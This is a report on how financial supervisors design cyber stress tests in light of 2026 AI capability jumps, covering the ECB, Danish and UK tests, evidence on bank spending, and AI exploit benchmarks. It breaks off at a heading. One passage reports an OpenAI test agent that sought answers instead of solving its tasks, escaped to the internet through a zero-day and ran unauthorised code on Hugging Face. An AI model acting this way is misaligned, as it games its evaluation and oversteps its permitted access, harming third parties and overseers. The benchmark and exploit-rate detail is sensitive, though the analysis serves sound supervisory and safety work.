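# Designing supervisory stress tests around scenarios of sudden AI capability jumps

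## Supervisory cyber tests and the AI advances of 2026

Financial supervisors are the public authorities that license and inspect banks, insurers and market infrastructures, and can order them to change how they operate. Market infrastructures are the payment, clearing and settlement systems through which money and securities move. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) share this role.

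Supervisors have two main ways to test how a firm would withstand a cyberattack. They give firms a written scenario and study the answers, or they arrange for hired specialists to attack a firm's live systems. Either kind of test takes many months to plan, run and report. In spring 2026, AI models quite suddenly became much better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Supervisors now have to test firms against attackers whose abilities may change before the test is over.

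### Four kinds of exercise

The best-known supervisory exercise, the solvency stress test, examines banks' finances rather than their computer systems. An authority writes an economic scenario, typically a deep recession with falling house prices and rising unemployment. Large banks then estimate how much they would lose over the next few years and how much capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) they would have left. A bank that does badly may have to hold more capital or pay less to its shareholders.

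In a cyber stress test the supervisor also writes the scenario, but the scenario is a loss of working systems. Supervisors tell a group of banks or market infrastructures that an attack has succeeded, for instance by corrupting the database behind customer accounts, and ask how they would respond, keep essential services going and restore the rest. The attack is hypothetical, and firms answer with plans, questionnaires and evidence from their own recovery exercises. After a poor result, supervisors usually give a firm a list of weaknesses to fix rather than demand capital, and the fixes can take a long time. In July 2026 the ECB's supervisory chair, Claudia Buch (2026), was still pressing banks in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* to close open findings, including those from the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test.

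A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is a controlled attack on a firm's live systems. The specialists who carry it out, called the red team, copy the methods of real criminals or states that threat intelligence has identified as threats to similar firms. Only a handful of people inside the firm know about the test. It usually covers a single firm whose failure would hurt others. There is no pass mark. If the red team gets through, the firm draws up a plan to close the gaps, and the supervisor follows it up.

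A sector-wide drill puts many firms and authorities through the same simulated crisis at the same time. They practise deciding together who calls whom, when to disconnect an affected bank from a payment system, and what to tell the public. The drill does not grade individual firms. Industry and authorities work together on the weaknesses it reveals, in the United Kingdom through bodies such as the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England and the trade association UK Finance chair together.

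These differences determine where an advance in AI can enter a test. A red team can use a new model, or imitate an attacker who has one. A cyber stress test or a drill has no live attacker, so its designers have to write the advance into the scenario by specifying what has broken, at how many firms at once, and how little time the firms have. A solvency test could capture only the resulting financial losses.

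### Flaws, exploits and two kinds of jump

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in an IT system that an attacker can use. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about. An exploit is working code or a method that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised access or cause damage. A patch is an update that closes the flaw. A critical service is one whose interruption would seriously harm customers or the financial system, such as card payments or the settlement of securities trades.

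Defenders have long relied on delays between these steps. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, explained how those delays are disappearing in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Researchers who find a serious flaw often give the vendor up to 90 days to prepare a patch before they publish. After publication, human experts still needed days or weeks to write an exploit. Current models can do it in minutes or hours. A patch also helps attackers because it shows them which part of the code was weak, and models can quickly work backwards from the repair to the flaw. A bank that tests a patch for a week before installing it is therefore exposed during that week to an attack that the patch has made easier.

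AI can change this picture suddenly in two ways. A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger or earlier than expected from the previous trend. An access jump is a sudden expansion in who can use an existing capability, through a release, a leak, a theft or a fall in price.

Capability jumps and access jumps can happen separately. Suppose a developer trains a model that writes exploits better than any before it and shares it with only fifty trusted firms. The worst attack possible with AI becomes more severe, but few additional people can carry it out. If thieves copy the model six months later and sell it, no AI system has gained any ability, but criminal groups that never employed an exploit writer can now produce exploits. In a test, a capability jump mainly raises the skill of the imagined attacker, while an access jump raises the number of attackers and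 the number of firms they can hit in the same week. A capability jump also allows more notice, because the developer normally learns of it before outsiders do and can warn them, while thieves give no warning.

Widely available AI models can pose a cyber risk even when they are not the best. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), written for the Financial Stability Institute, describes how a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attacker relied heavily on two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An entry-level subscription to Claude Code cost about $20 a month. Standard precautions such as patching could have dealt with many of the flaws involved. The ESRB judged in its formal warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026),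 that malicious actors will probably eventually obtain models comparable to the strongest ones, through leaks, theft, independent development or open release.

### The events of 2026

The year's first official call for AI stress tests concerned markets rather than cyber attacks. On 20 January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. The committee was concerned about market shocks that automated systems might trigger, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The committee also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach.

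Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on its behalf on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She rejected the accusation but agreed that stress testing and scenario analysis were valuable for understanding AI. Most of the work she described concerned the economy and financial markets, including simulations of AI trading agents that might all trade in the same direction. She said the Bank was also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

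The cyber part of that answer became urgent six days later, on 7 April, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access to about 50 organisations, including JPMorganChase, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first.

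Earlier models could already find zero-days. Crisanto and colleagues see Mythos Preview as different in how well it could turn flaws into working exploits. Andrew Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, later told the Treasury Committee that progress in some areas had exceeded experts' expectations, which makes this a capability jump rather than an ordinary improvement. He also said that success in a simulated network did not prove that a model could reliably attack a well-defended real target, and that the strongest models were costly to use at scale.

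Within days, British officials were in urgent talks with banks about the model, PYMNTS reported in *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. When the Treasury Committee published Breeden's letter on 16 April, its chair, Meg Hillier, cited Mythos as a sign of how fast the technology was moving. The committee had made its recommendation in January, before the concerns about Mythos arose.

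Access then widened in steps, according to a timeline by Crisanto and colleagues. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model with similar cyber capabilities, to the public on 23 April. On 7 May it offered selected defenders a variant that refused fewer legitimate security requests. Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to its restricted programme on 2 June. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards against cyber misuse, and gave selected defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

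On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it believed the government was reacting to a narrow method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department first let about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, return to Mythos 5, then lifted the controls altogether. Anthropic announced the decision on 30 June and began restoring access on 1 July, as Engadget reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

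Access to AI models can evidently shrink as abruptly as it grows, and this affects defenders too. The European Systemic Risk Board, writing while the restriction was still in force, concluded that EU institutions could not count on early access to future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

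On 7 July the ESRB published the formal warning it had adopted on 25 June, and Buch sent her warning letter to bank chief executives. The ESRB noted in *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) that it had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. On 9 July Bailey followed up on Breeden's promise to the Treasury Committee. He wrote that the Bank's work on AI scenarios extended to its system-wide cyber stress tests, which would probably need to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once.

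Later in July OpenAI admitted that an AI agent had escaped from one of its internal tests. The agent was supposed to solve a set of hacking problems but went looking for the answers instead. It used a zero-day vulnerability to reach the internet and ran unauthorised code on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test and supplied a lot of computing power, so Crisanto and colleagues caution against using the incident to judge what publicly available tools can do, but they treat it as early evidence that abilities seen in controlled tests can carry over to real systems.

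Bailey gave the last of the summer's warnings in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, which the Financial Stability Board (2026) published on 31 August. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. He wrote that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the market. He asked governments to support the safe release of new models, and firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several institutions or at suppliers they share. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that software companies were by then issuing more patches than before, but that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

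### Existing rules, carried out faster

Few authorities have written new rules in response. Crisanto and colleagues compared the reactions of authorities in eleven jurisdictions and found them converging on the position that existing requirements for cyber security and operational resilience still stand, and that firms must carry them out much faster and more intensively. The joint statement that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued in May is typical. It covers boards' understanding of frontier AI, faster repair of flaws, control of suppliers, and recovery, and ends with a note that none of this is a new expectation. In its guidance for British firms, CMORG expects the time allowed for repairs to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours.

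The ECB went further than most supervisors by asking banks for a written plan. Buch told the banks under direct ECB supervision that the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, still applied, and gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan. In the short term, the plans had to cover faster patching, better detection of intruders, and checks on whether suppliers could keep up, with priority for systems that face the internet. In the longer term, banks had to replace outdated technology and improve their ability to recover. Each bank's supervisory team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors progress, while the ECB compares all the plans and shares its conclusions with the industry. To free up staff at the banks, Buch postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February 2027 and offered to consider relief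 from other supervisory work case by case.

A few supervisors are also changing their own methods. Germany's BaFin has set up a division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than a full review, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority is developing a new framework for testing banks' response and recovery.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) takes a starker view in its report, which describes a structural increase in systemic cyber risk for which "no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists". Its formal warning is more guarded and applies the phrase to the case in which the risks strike many institutions and critical functions at the same time.

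The two positions are close on what a single firm should do. The ESRB, too, regards DORA as a comprehensive framework for managing technology risk, but it worries about risks that a firm cannot manage alone. Banks run much the same software and depend on the same few cloud companies, so one flaw can let attackers into many of them at once, and a bank cannot patch its supplier's systems. The ESRB thinks effective protection would require AI developers, software vendors, security firms, maintainers of open-source code, financial institutions and public authorities to act together.

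The main difficulty with "the same rules, faster" is that speed creates its own risks. Banks test patches before installing them because a bad update can bring down a critical service. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled computers around the world in July 2024. If critical patches arrive faster than a bank can test them, the bank must either stay exposed or risk causing an outage. Bailey made a similar point in July, warning that the volume of repairs could become a source of systemic risk even without an attack. Faster execution therefore helps only up to the pace at which a firm can safely change its systems, which supervisors can test. The ESRB's warning also lists the authorities' own capability, including the calibration of their stress tests, among the four areas under strain.

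## How a cyber stress test works and what it changes

Supervisors who want banks to recover faster from cyberattacks first need to know how fast banks can recover now. Real attacks provide little evidence, because severe ones are rare and victims do not always disclose the damage. Cyber stress tests can fill part of this gap, but few authorities have published much about theirs. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026), a brief from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, compares the tests of three that have: the ECB, the Bank of England and the Danish Financial Supervisory Authority.

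### Testing each bank or testing the system

An authority first has to decide whether it wants to learn about individual firms or the financial system. According to Baudino, this decision shapes almost everything else in the exercise.

In a firm-focused test, the supervisor looks for weaknesses in each bank. It usually makes participation compulsory, includes many banks so it can compare them, and sends them a long, detailed questionnaire. Each bank examines its own core business and assumes the attack has hit nobody else. Afterwards, the bank's regular supervisors follow up on the weaknesses.

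A system-focused test examines whether a market or service that everyone relies on would keep working. The authority invites a few important firms, which may include insurers and payment systems as well as banks, and they usually take part voluntarily. They all respond to the same shock in the same market. The questions are open-ended, and the firms meet in workshops to find out how their responses would affect one another. For instance, a bank that disconnects from a payment system to protect itself also stops paying everyone who was expecting money from it that day.

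The firm-focused design is easier to run with a hundred banks, but it is poorly suited to an access jump, in which many more attackers gain the same tools at once. A bank that assumes it is the only victim can plan to hire outside forensic specialists and count on its software supplier's full attention. If attackers hit thirty banks in the same week, those specialists and that supplier would have to choose whom to help first. Thirty individually good plans could therefore fail together, and supervisors would notice only if they compared the plans to see whether they relied on the same outside help.

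### From the scenario to the follow-up

Once the authority has chosen its objective, it writes a storyline describing what has gone wrong. The storyline has far fewer numbers than a solvency test scenario because every bank has different technology. Authorities often show banks a draft to check that it makes sense for their systems. They can make the scenario more severe by prolonging the outage, corrupting more data, or giving banks less time to respond. They can also release information in stages, so that banks at first do not know whether they face an attack or an ordinary fault.

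The storyline begins after the bank's defences have failed. The exercise does not assess the controls meant to stop an attack (McCaul, *Cyber risk*, presentation on behalf of the ECB, 2024). The ECB left prevention out because stopping every attack is extremely difficult (Tuominen, *Enhancing banks' resilience against cyber threats*, 2024).

This assumption makes the method fairly robust to a capability jump. If attackers have corrupted a bank's customer database, the bank has to rebuild it from backups whether the break-in took a team of experts six months or an AI model one afternoon. But a jump can change how many banks are down together, how soon the attackers return, and whether they have reached the backups too, so designers have to write those details into the scenario. The assumption also limits what anyone can conclude from a good result, since a bank may recover well and still be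 easy to break into.

Banks answer in writing, and some authorities also ask for a live recovery test, in which the bank restores a system from its backups. Written answers alone can hide weaknesses. For example, a bank may report that it can restore its account database in eight hours when nobody there has ever tried.

Even with a live recovery test, the exercise as a whole does not run in real time. Banks have weeks or months to work out responses that they would have only hours to decide on in a real crisis. Baudino sees this as an advantage because staff have time to find the weak points in their arrangements, and suggests adding live decisions to parts of later tests. The slow format is good for checking whether a plan is complete, but it provides much less evidence about whether executives would make sensible decisions under pressure and with incomplete information.

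Supervisors then challenge the answers. They compare similar banks, discuss the results in workshops and sometimes inspect banks on site. Their main concern is that banks' answers are too optimistic. Most banks set a recovery time objective, which is how quickly a system should be running again, and a recovery point objective, which is how much recent data they can accept losing. Baudino warns that banks may report by default that they would meet both.

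Finally, each bank may receive a confidential report on its performance. In a firm-focused test, supervisors usually expect the bank to fix the weaknesses found, although the test has no pass mark. In a system-focused test, much of the follow-up is joint industry work, for example on how firms should disconnect from a payment system and later reconnect.

### The ECB's test of 109 banks

The ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test is the largest of the published exercises and a clear example of the firm-focused approach. Andrea Enria, then chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, first mentioned it publicly in March 2023. The ECB sent banks a draft method and scenario outline that July, took comments until mid-August, and launched the test on 3 January 2024.

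In the scenario, attackers got past every defence and badly damaged the databases that each bank's core systems depend on. All 109 banks had to complete a 395-item questionnaire and submit supporting documents. The ECB chose 28 of the banks, covering different business models and countries, for closer examination. These banks had to run an actual recovery test and prove that it had worked, and supervisors visited them in March and April.

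Banks in the exercise had to show that they could respond to the attack and recover from it (ECB, 2024). To respond, they had to activate their crisis plans, inform customers, suppliers and law enforcement, work out which services the attack would affect, and find workarounds to keep operating. To recover, they had to restore backed-up data, coordinate with critical suppliers, get the affected areas running again, and revise their plans based on what they had learned.

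The ECB reported that banks had response and recovery frameworks in place, "but areas for improvement remain". It said it would encourage banks to plan for a wide enough range of scenarios, meet their own recovery objectives, properly assess their dependence on critical technology suppliers, and adequately estimate the losses from an attack. Presumably some banks fell short on these points, but the ECB did not publish how many or by how much.

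Each bank received its own findings, with deadlines. The test did not affect Pillar 2 Guidance, the extra capital that the ECB recommends to an individual bank on top of its binding requirements. But the findings fed into the ECB's annual review of each bank, and serious weaknesses could lead to a higher binding requirement later. Banks therefore had a financial reason to take the exercise seriously, though a weaker and less direct one than in a solvency test.

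### A week without a supplier in Denmark

Four banks (Danske Bank, Nykredit, Sydbank and Jyske Bank) and three data centres (Bankdata, BEC and JN Data) took part in the 2024 Danish test. The supervisor selected them because they are essential to the country's financial infrastructure. The test focused mainly on individual firms, but the supervisor also wanted to reduce the risk that a long outage would bring everyday life to a halt.

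In the first phase of the scenario, customers saw wrong amounts entering and leaving their accounts, and nobody knew why. The banks had to find the cause, correct the errors and decide how to keep serving customers. In the second phase, the banks learned of an attack on an outside company that ran critical IT operations. The company would need about a week to find a solution, so key banking functions would be unavailable for at least seven days. The supervisor did not let the banks assume they could restore the systems themselves.

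The supervisor ruled out a quick repair, which forced the banks to plan for a week of operating without their normal systems. In the ECB's scenario, a bank with good backups could restore its own databases, but in the Danish one its backups hardly mattered until the supplier had recovered. This makes the Danish design the more useful model for an attack on a shared dependency, meaning a supplier or piece of software that many firms rely on.

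The supervisor published five general lessons, which Baudino summarises. Firms should estimate recovery times cautiously and do much of the preparation beforehand. They should test over a long enough period, because the damage builds up each day. They also need good communication, inside the firm and with customers, and close coordination between business departments and IT. The participants received individual reports but faced no sanctions. The supervisor and Denmark's central bank have since run a second test, with live elements, to see how firms would work together in a similar disruption.

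### Payments by the end of the day

Supervisors in the United Kingdom judge whether a recovery is fast enough against an impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption of a service that a firm or authority has decided it can accept. Firms have to identify their important services, set a tolerance for each, and test whether they could stay within it in a severe but plausible scenario. If they could not, supervisors expect them to invest until they can.

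The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, also set a tolerance for the payment system in March 2021. It decided that the system should be able to make payments by the end of the day they are due (the value date). The FPC's tolerance can be stricter than one a bank would choose for itself, because a bank might survive two days without sending payments while the people and firms waiting for the money might not.

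In its 2022 cyber stress test, the Bank explored what would happen if firms missed this deadline because they could no longer trust their data. In the scenario, an attacker with help from a malicious insider changed payee details at two firms to redirect retail payments. The firms discovered the attack outside business hours. Participation was voluntary, and the Bank ran the test as a desktop exercise with no pass or fail.

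Corrupted data makes a fast recovery dangerous. If a bank resumes payments before it knows which account details are genuine, it may meet the deadline but send money to thieves. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) reported that the test had reinforced the FPC's view that hurrying to meet the deadline could sometimes harm financial stability more than missing it. The test also suggested that firms might be unable to restore a service until a third party, such as a payment system, had recovered.

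The FPC changed its tolerance accordingly in March 2023. It still expects critical payments to go through by the end of the value date, even under severe but plausible stress, and regards timely recovery as the best outcome. But where recovery would be harmful or impossible, firms should have other ways to limit the damage until the service returns. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* gives the example of a bank that offers customers an overdraft so they can keep shopping when an incoming payment has not arrived.

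The revised yardstick measures how quickly a firm can restore a payment service and how well it can protect others until then. In the Danish scenario, the banks' supplier needed a week, so no bank could have met an end-of-day deadline through repairs. A supervisor applying the original British tolerance would have learned only that every bank had failed. Under the revised version, the supervisor could still tell which banks were ready to provide emergency credit. The revision also makes the test harder to score, because someone has to judge whether a payment was impossible to restore and whether an overdraft was an adequate substitute.

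Breeden and Mackinnon also drew practical lessons from the 2022 test. They urged firms to practise rerouting payments through alternative systems at scale and to check that those systems had enough capacity. They said firms should also arrange in advance to get clean data from payment systems, develop tools to compare it with their own records, and prepare messages to the public. The industry also needed to settle who could take joint decisions outside business hours.

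The 2024 test moved from retail payments to wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. Banks took part, and insurers and building societies modelled the scenario as customers of the disrupted services. The three versions of the test were a suspected cyberattack, a confirmed one and a longer one, and each put the accuracy of settlement data in doubt. Firms had to model the effects on operations, finances and confidence, according to A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025).

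The version with only a suspected attack is useful because other firms have to decide what to do before anyone knows the facts. If they disconnect from the affected firm or payment system, they avoid contamination but interrupt payments, perhaps for a false alarm. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* lists a better understanding of disconnection among the main lessons, so that firms can stay connected where the risk allows.

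FIN.'s *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that participants were good at modelling scenarios and planning responses, but did not fully understand the FPC's tolerance or how their own problems could develop into financial instability. Firms cannot work towards the tolerance without understanding it, and by then it was more than three years old. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025), the Bank and its supervisory arm also warned that complex wholesale payments might have no substitute. For example, a fund may have no other way to settle a securities trade that fails, whereas a shopper whose card fails may be able to pay in cash.

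Another obstacle was firms' concern about their legal duty to treat customers fairly. To protect the financial system, a bank with limited capacity might have to send the most critical payments first and let other customers wait, which firms worried would conflict with that duty. The FCA therefore issued a statement on how the duty applies when firms prioritise payments for financial stability. This was a modest but concrete result of a stress test, and no bank could have achieved it by improving its own technology. The Bank's 2026 test, on the failure of a cloud provider, extends the approach to third parties.

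### Whether banks spend more

The best evidence on whether cyber stress tests change banks' behaviour comes from the ECB's test. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, BIS working paper, May 2026) uses confidential ECB data to compare what banks spent on IT security before and after the ECB announced the test.

In one model of cyber stress testing, banks have too little reason to invest in security because some of the benefit goes to the banks connected to them. Each unit of effort by any bank brings a benefit *b* to every bank, and effort *e* costs the bank that makes it *e*²/(2*θ*), where *θ* is higher for banks that can build defences cheaply. A bank that considers only itself stops when the cost of one more unit, *e*/*θ*, equals *b*, so it chooses *e* = *bθ*. With *N* banks, each unit is worth *Nb* to the system, so the best level for the system is *Nbθ*. The supervisor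 can narrow the gap by setting a benchmark and making it unpleasant to fall short. If the benchmark lies between what weak and strong banks already do, only the weak ones need to change.

To test this, Abidi and colleagues used the ECB's annual questionnaire on technology risk, which covers spending, staffing, outsourcing and incidents. They had complete records for 96 of the 109 banks. They compared 2019–2021 with 2023–2024 and left out 2022, because some banks reported their 2022 figures before Enria's announcement in March 2023 and others after it.

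Average spending on IT security rose by about 45% after the announcement, after adjusting for factors such as bank size and profitability. On its own, this is weak evidence of the test's effect, because every bank in the study took part and there is no untested group for comparison. Spending could have risen anyway, since prices and attacks increased in those years and banks were preparing for DORA, which applied from January 2025. As a share of operating costs, security spending rose only from 1.23% to 1.36%.

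Abidi and colleagues therefore compared two groups of tested banks. They estimated each bank's expected spending from its cyber risks, staff, technology and finances, then calculated how far its actual spending in 2020 and 2021 was above or below that estimate. They called the half that spent the least relative to their estimates laggards. If the test worked as the model predicts, laggards should have increased their spending more than the other half.

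Laggards increased their spending by about 81% more than the other banks. The estimate comes from a coefficient of 0.596 in a model of proportional changes (exp(0.596) − 1 ≈ 0.81). The table shows this result and narrower comparisons, all converted from the paper's coefficients in the same way.

| Comparison | Extra rise in spending | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Laggards and all other banks | 81% | Yes |
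| Lowest quarter and highest quarter | 471% | Yes |
| Second-lowest quarter and second-highest quarter | 3% | No |
| Laggards and others, among banks under high scrutiny | 90% | Yes |
| Laggards and others, among banks under low scrutiny | 21% | No |
| Laggards and others, among banks with more severe findings | 96% | Yes |
| Laggards and others, among banks with less severe findings | 80% | No |

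The effect comes almost entirely from the extremes. Abidi and colleagues conclude that the prospect of close examination pushed the weakest banks to catch up, even though the ECB had not threatened an automatic capital charge or published any individual bank's results. They call this the scrutiny channel. As evidence, they note that the two groups' trends did not differ significantly between 2019 and 2021, and that the gap opened in 2023.

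The evidence that scrutiny caused the increase in spending is weaker than this account suggests. Laggards with severe findings increased their spending by 96% more than their peers, and laggards with milder findings by 80%. Only one of these estimates is statistically significant, but they are so close that they give little reason to think the severity of findings mattered. The difference between high and low scrutiny is larger, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. Supervisors also recorded their findings and queries between January and July 2024, after spending had begun to rise, so those records can at most indicate which banks had expected tough scrutiny.

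Part of the 81% may also reflect banks returning to their usual spending without help from a supervisor. The formula for expected spending includes a separate constant for each bank, which absorbs any shortfall that persists from year to year. The remaining shortfall is closer to a temporary dip below the bank's usual level, and such dips tend to reverse on their own. This reversal would be strongest at the extremes and almost absent in the middle, which is also the pattern in the table.

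The raw figures fit this explanation rather well. Laggards' security spending rose from 5.5% to 9.2% of their IT running costs, while the other banks' fell from 12.6% to 9.2%. Pressure from supervisors could explain the rise but not the fall. The other banks did spend more on security in euros, so their IT running costs must have grown faster. The similar trends before 2023 are evidence against a simple reversal, but three years of data are not enough to rule one out.

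DORA could have had a similar effect, since a new law requires the most from the banks furthest behind. Abidi and colleagues write that they know of no other event likely to have affected laggards differently, but preparation for DORA seems an obvious candidate, and comparing laggards with other banks cannot separate its effect from that of the stress test. The test could still plausibly have made some banks spend more, because the announcement was public, the examination was intrusive and bank executives dislike poor findings. The 81% figure is probably better read as an upper estimate of that effect, although Abidi and colleagues consider it a lower bound because the other banks may have responded to the test too.

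### Whether banks became safer

The evidence on whether higher security spending made banks safer is mixed. Across all banks, the average number of successful attacks fell by about 13% after the announcement, and losses from attacks fell by more than half. However, losses vary so much between banks that a few bad cases can determine the average. The time banks took to detect an incident fell by 6%, but recovery, the ability the ECB had set out to test, took 48% longer.

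Abidi and colleagues attribute the longer recovery times to more sophisticated attacks, which may be right. Better detection could also contribute, if banks now record difficult incidents they would previously have missed. Either way, these figures are not evidence that the test made banks recover faster.

Comparing laggards with other banks is also inconclusive. The two groups did not differ significantly in how their successful attacks, losses, detection times or recovery times changed. Before the test, laggards had not suffered significantly more attacks or taken significantly longer to recover than other banks, which makes it less certain that their lower spending had been dangerous.

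One result in the test's favour is that the number of significant incidents laggards formally reported fell by about half relative to the other banks. This may reflect better defences, but Abidi and colleagues acknowledge that banks under closer observation may also have become more reluctant to classify an incident as significant.

Banks also made changes that could improve security over a longer period. The number of critical systems past the end of their supported life fell by 41% according to the paper, or by 34% on the conversion used for its main result. Such systems matter more now that AI models can find flaws quickly, because old software often no longer receives patches. But the fall was sector-wide, with no significant difference between laggards and other banks, so it could have many causes. Buch's reminder to banks in July 2026 also showed that not all findings led to prompt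 repairs.

### Results that outsiders cannot see

The main objection to cyber stress tests is that outsiders have to take the results on trust. After a solvency test, investors can see how much capital each bank would lose and compare banks. After the ECB's cyber test, the public learned that 109 unnamed banks had frameworks with room for improvement. That description would fit almost any set of results, so customers cannot use it to choose a bank and legislators cannot use it to judge whether supervision is working.

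A cyber stress test has no single figure comparable to a capital ratio. Baudino argues that written answers capture an operational failure better than a financial model would, because the model would depend on many subjective assumptions. This is a good reason not to reduce a bank's resilience to one score, but supervisors can still measure some results, such as how many hours a bank took to restore a system and whether that was within its own objective.

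Authorities defend the secrecy mainly on security grounds. The ECB gave few details to avoid helping hackers, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024). Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues also warn, in a summary of their research, that disclosing a bank's weaknesses can backfire when adversaries are looking for them.

This argument is convincing for named banks, and better AI models do not weaken it much. An attacker with a strong model can scan a bank's public website for flaws without the supervisor's help, but would find it much harder to discover from outside that the bank needs nine days to rebuild its account database, or that its backups share a password with its main systems. That information would be very valuable to a criminal who wants a ransom.

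The argument is less convincing for figures about the whole group. The ECB could have published how many of the 28 banks restored their systems within their own target time, without naming banks or describing their weaknesses. An attacker would gain almost nothing from that number, and the public could see whether it improved in the next test. The Danish and British authorities have published more specific lessons, although they have not published scores either.

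Secrecy also affects the research. Abidi and colleagues used confidential data, so independent researchers cannot check whether the 81% would hold under a different definition of a laggard. Three of the six authors work at the ECB, and one of them, Christoffer Kok, heads the division that runs its annual stress tests. They had the access and knowledge to do the study, and they report some unfavorable results, including the longer recovery times. But the most detailed evidence that the ECB's test worked comes partly from the ECB itself.

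## Measuring a jump in AI cyber capability

To include a capability jump in a stress test, a supervisor needs to know what AI models can do, how fast they have been improving, and whether a new result departs from that pace. Most public measurements come from AI developers, security researchers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. They test models on hacking problems that range from short puzzles to simulations of whole company networks. Scores depend heavily on the problems chosen. In autumn 2026, one new model scored seven times as high as its predecessor on one test and almost exactly the same on another.

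### From puzzles to networks

The simplest tests are isolated hacking challenges. AISI has 96 of them, covering skills such as breaking into websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest challenges suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Testers can repeat these challenges cheaply and compare models over several years. However, a real attacker has to combine dozens of such steps, and a model that can do each one alone may fail to combine them.

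AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help. "The Last Ones" represents a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" represents an industrial site. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, and the designers have left a route to the goal.

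In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Turning flaws into exploits

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI models turn flaws into working exploits. It contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and similar browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to write an exploit that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a secret value. Another AI model checks whether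 the exploit used the intended flaw or an easier one. OpenAI's agent was working on this benchmark when it broke into Hugging Face in July.

| Model | Exploits of the intended flaw | Exploits of any flaw | Intended-flaw exploits with standard defences on | Cost per intended-flaw exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 | $1,300 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 | $420 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 | $260 |
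| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 | Not published |

Wang and colleagues left standard defences off in the main runs, such as loading a program at a random memory address so that an attacker cannot predict where its code will be. They then switched these defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. The defences stopped most exploits, including all of Opus 4.6's, but 45 of Mythos Preview's still worked.

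The cost column shows the estimated cost of all 898 tasks divided by the number of successes, so it includes the cost of failures. GPT-5.5 cost more per attempt than Opus 4.6 ($35 against $22) but succeeded more often, so each working exploit cost about a fifth as much. A real attacker could pay less by choosing promising flaws, or more if the target had its defences switched on.

### A simple test for a jump

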